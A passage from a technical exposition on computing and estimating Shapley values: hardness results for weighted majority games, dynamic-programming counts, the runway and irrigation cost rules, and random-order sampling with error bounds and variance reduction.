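The Shapley value is easy to compute in their main example. Suppose n cities share the income from a network of highways, and a coalition earns the income from the highways that connect its own members. Each highway's income is the dividend of a pair of cities, so each city's Shapley value is half the total income from its highways. With 51 cities, there are at most 1,275 highway incomes to add up. The game of the owner and his workers has the same form, with highways only between the owner and each worker.

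By contrast, Deng and Papadimitriou proved in the same paper that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority games, where each player has a whole number of votes and a coalition wins with more than half of the total. Some papers cite this result as NP-hardness, which is true but weaker.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. One such question is whether some of the numbers on a list add up to half the total. Finding the right numbers may be hard, but checking them only requires adding them up. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP.

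#P is the class of counting problems that go with these questions, such as how many selections from the list add up to half. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Counting is at least as hard as answering yes or no, since anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether there are any. So no fast method for a #P-complete problem exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every question in NP has a fast method too.

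Deng and Papadimitriou's proof turns a counting problem into an election. Take the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose total is 10. Create a player with each of these numbers of votes, and add a fifth player with one vote. There are now 11 votes, and a coalition needs 6. The fifth player is pivotal only if the players before him have exactly 5 votes, which is half of the original total. Two selections give 5, namely 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and each has two members. His Shapley value is therefore

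2 × [2! × 2!/5!] = 2 × 1/30 = 1/15.

Conversely, if we know that his value is 1/15, we can divide it by 1/30 to get the number of solutions, two. This works whenever all the solutions have the same number of members, and counting them is still #P-complete under that restriction.

Strictly, the theorem concerns n! × φ_i, the number of orders in which player i is pivotal, because a count must be a whole number. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) strengthened it by showing that one can convert any instance of a #P problem into a voting game and recover the answer from this number alone. The paper also showed that the number cannot always equal the answer. With four or more players, each coalition is exactly the set of players before i in an even number of orders, and with fewer players there are at most six orders, so no player in any voting game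 is pivotal in exactly seven.

Some questions that look easier are also hard. Matsui and Matsui report in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that deciding whether the smallest player has any power is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP), as is deciding whether the two largest players differ in power. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra considered an airline choosing between two alliances and proved that deciding which would give it more voting power is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

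Approximating the value is also hard if the error must be small relative to the value. Any estimate within a factor of two of the truth must be 0 exactly when the true value is 0, so it would show whether the player has any power. An estimate that may be off by 0.01 in either direction would not, because it can be 0 for a player whose value is tiny but positive.

### Counting coalitions by size and votes

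The hard cases of weighted voting involve numbers with many digits. When the votes are small whole numbers, exact computation is practical because many coalitions have the same size and the same total number of votes, so we only need to count the coalitions with each size and vote total.

Let c(k, w) be the number of coalitions with k members and w votes in total. Before adding any players, only the empty coalition exists, so c(0, 0) = 1 and all other entries are 0. When we add a player with w_j votes, each coalition of the enlarged group either leaves him out or includes him, so

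new c(k, w) = old c(k, w) + old c(k − 1, w − w_j).

To find player i's value, we build this table from all the other players. If q is the number of votes needed to win, player i is pivotal when the players before him have at least q − w_i votes but no more than q − 1. His value is therefore

φ_i = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × [c(k, q − w_i) + … + c(k, q − 1)],

where the sum runs over sizes k from 0 to n − 1, and entries for negative numbers of votes count as 0.

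Suppose four players have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs 6. For the player with 4 votes, the table of the other three looks like this.

| Members | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose four players have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a coalition needs 6 votes to win. The player with 4 votes is pivotal if the players before him have from 2 to 5 votes in total, which is true of two coalitions of one member and three of two members. Each has weight 1! × 2!/4! = 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12, so his Shapley value is 5/12. The same steps give 1/12 for the player with 1 vote and 1/4 for each of the players with 3 and 2 votes, who therefore have equal power.

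In the Electoral College, the players are the 50 states and the District of Columbia, assuming that all the electors of a state vote together. There are 538 votes, and a candidate needs 270. To find one player's value, we count the coalitions of the other 50 by size, from 0 to 50, and by total votes, from 0 to 269. This table has 51 × 270 = 13,770 entries, and updating them for each of the 50 players takes about 690,000 additions. States with equal votes have equal values, so the 1990s vote numbers that Matsui and Matsui used require only 21 tables. The whole computation takes about 14 million additions, compared with 2.3 × 10¹⁵ coalitions.

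According to their survey, a workstation computed the indices in a few minutes. The largest state has 10.04 percent of the votes (54) and 10.81 percent of the power, while each of the smallest has 0.56 percent of the votes (3) and 0.54 percent of the power. Mann and Shapley (1962) had already found this bias toward large states by exact calculation in *Values of Large Games, VI*.

For one player, the method takes a number of steps proportional to n²q. This is consistent with the hardness result because the table grows with q, not with the number of digits in q, so adding one digit to every player's votes makes the table ten times wider. For games with few players and very large numbers of votes, an algorithm by Klinz and Woeginger takes a number of steps proportional to n² × 2^(n/2), regardless of how large the votes are.

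We can also avoid building a new table for each player. Build one table c for all n players, and let c_i be the table without player i. Each coalition in c either leaves him out or consists of him and a coalition in c_i, so

c_i(k, w) = c(k, w) − c_i(k − 1, w − w_i).

Working upward from k = 0, this removes a player in a single pass through the table, so the total cost for all n players is again proportional to n²q. Uno achieved this in 2012. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced the cost to nq log q. They treat the table as the coefficients of a polynomial, an idea that goes back to Cantor, and use the fast Fourier transform to multiply long polynomials quickly. These figures count each arithmetic operation as one step. With many players the entries become very long numbers, and Kakimura and Terai note that computing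 with them in full could multiply the time by n.

### Sharing the cost of a runway

In some games the shortcut is simple enough to use by hand. Suppose several aircraft share a runway, and larger aircraft need a longer one. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves the others, so the cost of a coalition is the cost of the runway its largest member needs. Here v(S) is a cost instead of a gain, so a player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the cost.

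Suppose a small aircraft needs a runway costing $6 million, a medium one $10 million and a large one $18 million. We can divide the runway into three stretches and split the cost of each stretch equally among the aircraft that need it.

| Stretch | Cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by all three | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Needed by medium and large | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Needed by large only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
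| Total | 18 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

These are the Shapley values. In any order of arrival, the first aircraft that needs a stretch adds the full cost of that stretch to the bill, and later ones add nothing for it. The medium aircraft is equally likely to arrive before or after the large one, so each pays for the second stretch in half of the orders, or 2 million on average. As a check, the medium aircraft adds 4, 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0 million in the six orders, which averages 4 million.

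For n aircraft with costs c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ, the same argument gives

φ_i = c₁/n + (c₂ − c₁)/(n − 1) + … + (c_i − c_{i−1})/(n − i + 1).

Once the aircraft are sorted by cost, a single pass along the list gives all the values, even if the players are thousands of separate landings. The dividend formula would be a poor choice here because, if every aircraft has a positive cost, every coalition has a nonzero dividend and the formula again has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. For example, the dividend for the small and medium aircraft is 10 − 6 − 10 = −6.

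Littlechild and Owen published this result in 1973, in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*. They observed that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value. Thomson writes in *Cost allocation and airport problems* (2014) that people new to the problem often suggest this rule themselves. He also shows that no group of aircraft pays more than a runway built for that group alone would cost. In the example, the small and medium aircraft together pay 6 million, while a runway for just those two would cost 10 million.

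The same rule works for an irrigation ditch with branches, which Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, treat as a generalization of the runway. In one of their examples, farm 1 has its own ditch from the stream, costing 12. Another ditch, costing 5, leads to farm 2, and a further section, costing 8, continues to farm 3. Farm 1 pays 12. Farms 2 and 3 split the cost of the section they share, so farm 2 pays 5/2 = 2.5 and farm 3 pays 2.5 + 8 = 10.5. Each farm has only one route to the stream, so the sections it needs do not depend on who else takes part. If the network contains a loop, a farm may have two routes, and the cheaper one can depend on which sections its partners already use. The cost then no longer splits into fixed sections with fixed users, and Thomson's survey does not cover such networks.

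## Estimating the value from random orders

When a game has too many players for us to evaluate every coalition and no shortcut for computing the Shapley value, we can estimate it. The value is an average over n! orders, and a random sample can estimate an average well even if it leaves out most of the cases, as a poll does with voters.

### The algorithm

1. Set a running total of 0 for each player.
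2. Draw an order at random, with all n! orders equally likely. One way is to pick the first player at random from all n, the second from the n − 1 who are left, and so on.
3. Add the players to the empty coalition one at a time in that order. After each arrival, evaluate the new coalition, subtract the worth it had before, and add the difference to the total of the player who has just arrived.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have used m orders.
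5. Divide each total by m.

Parra Serret (2022), in *Càlcul del valor de Shapley*, works through a small case. Players 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 3 and 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 5 together, players 1 and 3 earn 7, players 2 and 3 earn 4, and all three earn 10. Here is a sample of m = 3 orders:

| Order of arrival | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Estimate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 adds | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
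| Player 2 adds | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Player 3 adds | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3.67 | 2.83 |

Three orders are clearly too few. Player 1 has the highest value and gets the lowest estimate.

One pass through an order gives a contribution for every player. The worth of the coalition after one player arrives is also the worth before the next one does, so we need to compute it only once. Mitchell and colleagues count n + 1 evaluations per order, including the empty coalition, which is about half of what we would need if we evaluated both coalitions for every contribution. We can avoid a few more evaluations because v(∅) is 0 and v(N) is the same in every order, so m orders need at most m(n − 1) + 1 evaluations. With 51 players and 10,000 orders, that is 500,001 evaluations, which take half a second at a million per second. Evaluating every coalition at that rate would take 71 years.

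Voting games need even less computation, because each order has exactly one pivotal player. *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (2021) describes a procedure that adds up the votes in order of arrival until they reach the number needed to win, then credits 1 to the last player added. If evaluations are slow and extra members never make a winning coalition lose, we can find the pivotal player by repeated halving. With 51 players, we first test whether the first 26 win, then continue in the half that contains the pivotal player, and need at most six evaluations.

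### What every sample gets right

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. By definition of the Shapley value, player i's contribution in a random order averages φ_i, so it is an unbiased estimate of φ_i, and so is the mean of m such contributions. In the glove game, a single order gives player 3 either 0 or 1, and these results average 2/3, which is player 3's Shapley value.

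Some properties of the Shapley value hold exactly for the estimates from any sample of orders. The contributions in each order add up to v(N), so the estimates do too, and overestimating one player means underestimating at least one other. A null player adds 0 in every order, so its estimate is exactly 0. If we use the same orders for two games and for their sum, each player's estimate in the sum is the sum of its estimates in the two games.

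The estimates can violate only one of the four axioms, symmetry. In the glove game, players 1 and 2 get equal estimates only if the orders 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1 come up equally often in the sample. If we know that two players are interchangeable, we can give each the average of their estimates, which is still unbiased and usually more accurate.

The estimate is one of Weber's random-order values, with probability 1/m on each of the m orders we drew. In a convex game every such value is in the core, so even an inaccurate estimate for the three municipalities' water plant would give no group of them a reason to leave.

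### The standard error

The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. Player 3 in the glove game adds 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so the variance of his contribution is

2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)² = 2/9.

If a player's contribution in one order has variance σ², the sum of the contributions in m independent orders has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so the estimate has variance σ²/m and standard error σ/√m. For player 3 and m = 100, the standard error is √(2/900) ≈ 0.047, so the estimate will usually fall between about 0.62 and 0.71. For player 1, whose contribution has variance 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36, the standard error is 0.037.

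Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many orders, and each additional correct decimal takes a hundred times as many. The formula does not include n, so a game with a thousand players needs no more orders than a game with three if σ is the same, although each order takes more evaluations.

We seldom know σ², but we often know the range r, the difference between the largest and smallest contributions a player can make. The variance is at most r²/4, reached when the player makes each of the two extreme contributions half of the time. For a player who always adds 0 or 1, the variance is φ_i(1 − φ_i), which is at most 1/4.

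### From the Electoral College to general games

In 1960 Irwin Mann and Shapley published *Values of Large Games, IV*, a RAND memorandum that estimated the power of the states in the US Electoral College by Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random draws. According to Miller's *Voting Power in the U.S. Electoral College* (2007), these simulations showed that large states have only modestly more power than their share of the votes. In 1962 Mann and Shapley calculated the values of the 51 players exactly, and the results agreed with the earlier estimates.

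The standard error determines how many orders must be sampled to detect a bias this small. Miller gives exact values for the 538 electoral votes as allocated in 2007. California had 55 votes, or 10.2 percent of the total, and 11.0 percent of the power. Its contribution equals 1 in about 11 percent of orders and 0 in the rest, so σ ≈ 0.313. The gap of 0.8 percentage points between its shares of power and votes is twice the standard error when m is about 6,000.

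At the other end, each of the smallest states had 0.558 percent of the votes and 0.540 percent of the power. To detect that gap for one such state in the same way, we would need about 725,000 orders. But the eight players with three votes each, including the District of Columbia, are interchangeable, so we can add their estimates together and need only about 87,000 orders. The bias changes direction at around 20 votes, where power and votes are almost exactly in proportion.

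Later authors often overlook the 1960 study. Illés and Kerényi, for example, credit the idea of sampling to *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), by Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada. That paper added an analysis for cooperative games in general. Its method is polynomial in the sense that, if we can compute each worth quickly, the total work for a given m grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The paper also covers the other semivalues, such as the Banzhaf value. Most later methods that average marginal contributions still sample them in the same way, according to *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025), though many add refinements such as stratified or paired sampling.

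Castro, Gómez and Tejada tested the method on games with known values, including the Electoral College with the vote numbers of an earlier period, when the largest state had 45 votes. Parra Serret reports that with m = 100 million orders, the average error over the 51 players was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.000115. The method did better than an approximation based on Owen's integral form. But no state's standard error is more than about 0.00003 at that sample size, so chance would not normally produce an error as large as 0.000115. Rounding in the reference values may explain part of it.

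Another test game has a much larger variance. Suppose 100 houses stand in a ring and need a connection to a water source. Connecting a house directly costs 101, and connecting it to a neighbor costs 1, so the cheapest network for all of them costs 101 + 99 = 200 and each house's Shapley value is 2. But no house ever adds 2 in a single order:

- If neither neighbor has arrived yet, the house needs its own direct connection and adds 101.
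- If one neighbor has arrived, it adds 1.
- If both have arrived, it joins two stretches of houses, which makes one direct connection unnecessary, and adds 1 + 1 − 101 = −99. The last house of all is an exception, because it closes the ring and adds 1.

The first two cases and the last one each have probability 1/3. The standard deviation σ is about 81. With 1,000 orders, the standard error is about 2.6, which is more than the value we want to estimate. Reducing the standard error to 1 percent of the value would take about 16 million orders.

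### Guarantees for a finite sample

A standard error describes the typical size of an error, but to choose m in advance, we want a guarantee that the error is at most ε, except with small probability δ.

Castro, Gómez and Tejada used the central limit theorem, which implies that the mean of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. A normally distributed estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95 percent of the time. For δ = 0.05 we therefore need 1.96 × σ/√m ≤ ε, or m ≥ 1.96² × σ²/ε². If σ² is unknown, r²/4 can replace it.

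Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the central limit theorem describes the limit as m grows. For any finite m, the estimate's distribution is only approximately normal, and we cannot say how far from normal it is without knowing more about the player's contributions.

How much this matters depends on the game. In a glove market with 50 right and 50 left gloves, each player adds 1 in half of the orders. With m = 100 and σ² = 1/4, the formula gives a 95 percent probability that the error is at most 0.098. The true probability is slightly lower, at 94.3 percent. The formula is much less reliable when players rarely contribute anything and we estimate σ² from the sample. In another of the 2009 test games, 1,000 players have one vote each and a coalition wins with more than 500, so each player's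 value is 0.001. In a sample of 1,000 orders, a given player has a 37 percent chance of never being pivotal. His estimated value and standard error are then both 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is exact.

Maleki and colleagues replaced the normal approximation with two inequalities that hold for every m. Both follow from Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has mean μ, the probability that it is at least a is at most μ/a. Otherwise, the values of at least a would alone bring the mean above μ.

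Chebyshev's inequality applies this to the squared error of the estimate, which has mean σ²/m. The error is ε or more exactly when the squared error is at least ε², and the probability of that is at most σ²/(mε²). Making this no greater than δ requires

m ≥ σ²/(δε²).

Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range r. Let D be the total of the m contributions minus mφ_i, so that an overestimate of ε or more means D ≥ mε. For any t > 0, this is the same as e^(tD) ≥ e^(tmε), and by Markov's inequality its probability is at most the mean of e^(tD) divided by e^(tmε). Because the orders are independent, the mean of e^(tD) is a product of m equal factors, one for each order. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that each factor is at most e^(t²r²/8). The probability is therefore at most

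exp(mt²r²/8 − tmε),

which is smallest at t = 4ε/r², where it equals exp(−2mε²/r²). The same holds for underestimates, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2mε²/r²). Making this no greater than δ requires

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For r = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689, so m must be at least 18,445. This table compares the three methods for r = 1 and ε = 0.01, with the variance at its largest possible value of 1/4.

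| Method | Orders for δ = 0.05 | Orders for δ = 0.001 | Holds for every m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 9,604 | 27,069 | No |
| Hoeffding | 18,445 | 38,005 | Yes |
| Chebyshev | 50,000 | 2,500,000 | Yes |

With Hoeffding's inequality, a much smaller δ requires only moderately more orders, because the number required grows with ln(2/δ). Chebyshev's inequality is better when we know that the variance is small. If σ² is 0.01, it requires only 2,000 orders for δ = 0.05, while Hoeffding's inequality still requires 18,445. Solving Hoeffding's condition for ε gives an error of r√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). Maleki and colleagues describe this error as proportional to r/m, but their own formula makes it proportional to r/√m.

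The range r of a player's contributions is easy to get wrong. In *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) treat the examples used to train a machine learning model as the players, and the accuracy of a model trained on a coalition as that coalition's worth. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and they take r to be 1. But adding an example can also make a model less accurate, so contributions can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and r is 2. The number of orders needed is proportional to r², so the guarantee needs 73,778 orders instead of 18,445. Each order also requires training a new model for each example added.

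These figures are for one player. Since one order serves everyone, the same sample gives every player the same guarantee, but each of them has his own 5 percent chance of a large error. The probability that at least one of n players has a large error is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities. This holds even though all the estimates come from the same orders. We can therefore allow each player a probability of only δ/n, which gives

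m ≥ r² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²).

For the 51 players of the Electoral College, this is 38,104 orders, and for a million players it is 87,522. So the number of orders needed to make all the estimates accurate at once grows very slowly with the number of players.

### When the value itself is small

An error of 0.01 is small for a player whose value is 2/3, but it makes the estimate useless for a player whose value is 0.001. If the players share a total of 1, their average value is 1/n, so a fixed ε becomes less useful as players are added. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they estimated the values of 20 images with 1,000 orders. They repeated the calculation 50 times and found that the estimates varied too much, relative to the values, to be used for setting prices.

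A committee of 21 shows how bad this can get. A motion passes if 11 of the first 20 members support it. The 21st member's vote counts in only one case: if one particular group of ten supports the motion and the other ten do not, his support makes it pass. He is pivotal only if exactly those ten arrive before him, so his value is

10! × 10!/21! = 1/3,879,876.

With a sample of 18,445 orders, his estimate is 0 in 99.5 percent of cases. The guarantee still holds, since 0 is well within 0.01 of his value, but the estimate does not distinguish him from a member with no power. If he is pivotal in one of the orders, his estimate is 1/18,445, about 210 times too high. We would need 11.6 million orders for a 95 percent chance of seeing him pivotal at least once, and 388 million to reduce the standard error to a tenth of his value.

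Other methods face the same difficulty. There are 184,756 groups of ten among the other 20 members. If we don't know which group matters, an evaluation helps only if it tests that group together with the 21st member. A method that makes 18,445 evaluations therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of finding a group chosen at random. If the committee had 60 other members and the group had 30, there would be about 10¹⁷ possible groups. In *Approximating Power Indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2008) proved limits of this kind for power indices and concluded that no approximation algorithm, randomized or not, can do much better than sampling for general games.

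### Games where relative accuracy is provable

To estimate a value to within, say, 10 percent of itself, we need to know that it is not too small compared with the player's largest contribution. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division by Contribution*, found a class of games where this is always true. In these games, a group divides resources such as a research budget, and the worth of a coalition is the most its members could produce if they had all the resources to themselves. Each member's output has diminishing returns, so the second half of a budget adds no more than the first half.

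In one of their examples, five research proposals compete for 200,000 dollars, and each can use up to 100,000. Proposals A to E produce 10, 3.1, 3, 2 and 1 units of benefit per thousand dollars. Proposal E adds 100 units if it arrives first or second, when there is still money for it, and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 2/5 × 100 = 40. Proposal A always adds at least 700 units because it can displace a less productive proposal, and its value is about 857.

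No member can ever add more than he would produce with all the resources, which we can call his r. He adds exactly r when he arrives first. That happens in one order out of n, and he never adds a negative amount, so his value is at least r/n. An error of r/n times ε is therefore at most a fraction ε of his value. Putting this smaller error into Hoeffding's condition for all players gives

m ≥ n² ln(2n/δ)/(2ε²).

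For 100 members, errors of at most 10 percent and δ = 0.05, this is about 4.1 million orders. Bei and colleagues use nine times as many for a given ε, because they use the estimates to divide the resources and want the final division to be within ε of the best possible. They need relative accuracy because they try to give every member the same fraction of their Shapley value, and a member whose estimate was 0 could end up with nothing.

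The n² comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't depend on how rarely the largest contribution occurs. If a contribution x is always between 0 and r, then x² is at most rx, so σ² is at most rφ_i − φ_i². Since r is at most nφ_i here, σ² is at most (n − 1)φ_i², and the standard error is at most √((n − 1)/m) times the value. With 100 members, 9,900 orders are enough to keep the standard error within 10 percent of the value.

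The same reasoning applies beyond the division of resources. An aircraft adds the most to the cost of a shared runway when it arrives first, because it then adds the cost of the full length it needs. In a convex game without negative contributions, each player adds the most when he arrives last, which also happens in one order out of n. Maleki and colleagues mention a sampling algorithm for these games by Liben-Nowell and others, who used Chebyshev's inequality. The safe whose n locks need n different keys reaches the bound. Each key-holder adds 1 when he arrives last and 0 otherwise, so his standard error is exactly √((n − 1)/m) times his value.

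## Reducing the variance of sampled orders

With m independent random orders, a player's standard error is σ/√m, which falls only as m grows. We can get a smaller error from the same number of evaluations by choosing dependent orders, so that some of the chance variation between contributions cancels or never arises. Each such method removes one part of the variance σ², so its benefit depends on how large that part is in the game.

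### Sampling each position separately

Player i's Shapley value is the average of his mean contributions at the n positions in the order. Stratified sampling estimates each of these means from its own samples and then averages the n estimates. To sample a contribution at position k, we draw k − 1 of the other players at random and compute how much i adds to their value.

The variance of a contribution in a random order is the sum of two parts:

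σ² = the average variance within a position + the variance of the position means.

The second part arises because, in a random sample, a player may land in his good positions too often or too rarely. Giving every position the same number of samples prevents this, so the variance of the estimate becomes the first part divided by m, which is never more than σ²/m.

In the glove game, player 3 adds 0 when he arrives first and 1 when he arrives second or third. All of his variance of 2/9 lies between positions, so three samples, one for each position, give exactly 2/3. Player 1 adds 0 when he arrives first or last. When he arrives second, he adds 1 if player 3 came first and 0 if player 2 did. These cases are equally likely, so the variance in that position is 1/4. The average variance within a position is (0 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/12, so stratifying by position reduces his variance per sample by 40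 percent, from 5/36 to 1/12.

However, sampling each player separately in each position takes two evaluations per contribution, while a pass through a random order takes about one. With 100 players there are 10,000 combinations of player and position, so even one sample of each takes about 20,000 evaluations.

In the ring of 100 houses, the extra evaluations can cancel the gain from stratifying. Each neighbor that is already connected lowers a house's contribution by 100, so when a fraction q of the other houses has arrived, the average contribution is 101 − 200q. This steady fall along the order accounts for about half the variance. Stratifying therefore halves the variance, but if each contribution also takes twice as many evaluations, nothing is gained. Illés and Kerényi describe the game as totally resistant to stratification, though strictly the variance does fall.

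### Choosing how many samples each position gets

Positions can get different numbers of samples. If position k has standard deviation σ_k and gets m_k samples, it adds σ_k²/(n²m_k) to the variance of the estimate. One more sample there lowers the variance by about σ_k²/(n²m_k²). The best allocation makes this reduction the same in every position, since otherwise we could move a sample to where it reduces the variance more. So m_k should be proportional to σ_k. This rule is called optimum or Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The variance is then the square of the average σ_k, divided by the total number of samples m, while equal numbers of samples give the average of the σ_k², divided by m.

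For player 1 in the glove game, the standard deviations in the three positions are 0, 1/2 and 0. The rule therefore puts every sample in the second position, which reduces the variance from 1/12 to (1/6)² = 1/36, a fifth of the 5/36 that independent orders give.

In practice we don't know the σ_k, so we estimate them in a pilot round and use the estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. This can go wrong when large contributions are rare. The 21st member of the committee in the previous section matters to only one group of ten, so a pilot round would almost certainly find no variation in any position. The estimates would then all be zero, and we couldn't use the rule to allocate the remaining samples.

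In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (2017), Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues applied optimum allocation to the sampling method three of them had published in 2009. They reported gains of about 30 percent on average and more than 80 percent in the best case.

Maleki and colleagues had proposed stratifying by coalition size in 2013, using bounds on the contributions instead of their variances. Their test case was a class of games in which a coalition's worth is at most a fixed multiple of its size. The range of a player's contributions then grows with his position, and Hoeffding's inequality allows each sample to have its own range. Its exponent contains the sum of r_k²/(n²m_k), where r_k is the range in position k. This is the variance formula with r_k in place of σ_k, so the best guarantee comes from making m_k proportional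 to r_k. The number of samples needed is

m ≥ r̄² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²),

where r̄ is the average range over the positions. Without strata, r̄ would be the largest range. Suppose that s players can earn at most s dollars and that adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. A player in position k then adds between 0 and k dollars. With 100 players the average range is 50.5 and the largest is 100, so the guarantee takes about a quarter as many samples.

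### Pairing each order with its reverse

Another method samples whole orders and uses each one both forwards and backwards. The reverse of a random order is also a random order, so the estimate remains unbiased. The players' marginal contributions in each order add up to v(N), so their estimates do too. Sampling separately for each position does not guarantee this.

Let ρ be the correlation between a player's contributions in an order and in its reverse. With m orders in m/2 pairs, the variance of his estimate is

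(σ²/m) × (1 + ρ).

Pairing each order with its reverse lowers the variance if ρ is negative and raises it if ρ is positive. In the glove game, if player 3 arrives second in an order, he also arrives second in its reverse. He adds 1 both times, so the pair's mean is 1. If he arrives first in one order, he arrives last in the other. He adds 0 and 1, so the mean is 1/2. The pair's mean has variance 1/18, compared with 1/9 for the mean of two independent orders. For player 1 the variance falls less, from 5/72 to 4/72.

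Pairing an order with its reverse reduces variance most when the dividends belong to small coalitions. A player collects a coalition's dividend when he arrives last among its members. In a coalition of two players, he is last in exactly one of the two orders, so every pair gives him half the dividend and this dividend adds no variance. In a coalition of t members, he is last in each order with probability 1/t, but never in both. The correlation between the amounts he collects in the two orders is therefore −1/(t − 1), which is −1 for two members, −1/2 for three and −1/9 for ten.

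One order and its reverse therefore give exact values whenever only single players and pairs have dividends. This covers the cities with their highways, the owner and his workers, and the three municipalities with their water plant. Pairing is also exact for the market with 50 right and 50 left gloves, although larger groups have dividends there. A player with a right glove adds 1 if left gloves outnumber right ones among the players before him. Since the market has equally many of each, this happens in exactly one of the two orders, so his average over the two is always 1/2.

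Pairing an order with its reverse can also increase the variance, as in the three-player majority game, where any two players can win. The player who arrives second is pivotal, and he is also second in the reverse order. The reverse order therefore adds no information, and the variance is 2/9 per pair of orders, compared with 1/9 for two independent orders, which take the same number of evaluations. In terms of dividends, each pair of players has a dividend of 1 and all three together have −2. The last player to arrive collects two dividends of 1 and the −2, which cancel. Averaging an order with its reverse removes the variation from the two-player dividends but only part of the variation from the three-player dividend, and nothing offsets the rest.

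In every voting game where exactly one of any two opposing camps wins, a player who is pivotal in an order is also pivotal in its reverse. If the players before i lose without him and win with him, then the players after him also lose without him and win with him. In the US Electoral College, the only exception is a player who arrives when exactly 269 votes are already present. Pairing each order with its reverse nearly doubles the variance there, so using pairs by default would give worse estimates than Mann and Shapley obtained in 1960.

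### Searching for a better partner

In 2019, Illés and Kerényi described a computer procedure for finding the second order. For one player at a time, it looks for a fixed rearrangement of places, such as swapping whoever is 3rd with whoever is 88th, whoever is 10th with whoever is 61st, and so on.

1. Draw m₁ random orders and record the player's contribution in each.
2. For every two places, swap the players in those places in each order, and measure how the new contributions covary with the old ones.
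3. Take the pair of places with the lowest covariance, then the lowest among pairs that use neither of these places, and continue until no places are left to match.
4. Draw new random orders, apply all the chosen swaps to each, and average the contributions from both versions.

They call the result an ergodic sample. Its orders depend on one another, but the average still converges to the Shapley value. They ran the procedure 1,000 times for each of several settings in eight games. This table gives the lowest correlation the search reached and the best ratio of the estimate's standard deviation to that of an estimate from independent orders with the same total work.

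| Game | Lowest correlation | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Worth ⌊s/2⌋, 100 players | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Worth s², 100 players | −0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ring of 100 houses | −0.93 | 0.57 |
| 50 right and 50 left gloves | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| Bankruptcy, 100 creditors | −0.56 | 0.70 |
| Electoral College, 51 players | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Runway, 100 aircraft | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Equal votes, 100 players | −0.01 | 0.97 |

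The search uses about m₁n²/6 contributions before the estimate begins. For the ring, with m₁ = 1,000 and a budget of 1.7 million contributions, this left enough for only 16,667 pairs of orders, and the standard deviation was 3.19 times that of independent orders. The ratio of 0.57 required a budget of 4 million contributions.

In the ring, the swaps nearly reversed the order, and a plain reversal would have been better and requires no search. A neighbor that arrives before a house in one order arrives after it in the other, so the house's two contributions add up to 202 − 200 = 2, and their mean is 1. The only exception is a house that is first in one order and last in the other, whose mean is 51. The variance of a pair's mean is about 49, compared with 3,283 for two independent orders. The correlation between the two contributions is −0.985, and the ratio of standard deviations is 0.12.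 A standard error of 1 percent then takes about 245,000 orders instead of 16 million. Reversal is also exact in the glove market and in the first two games in the table.

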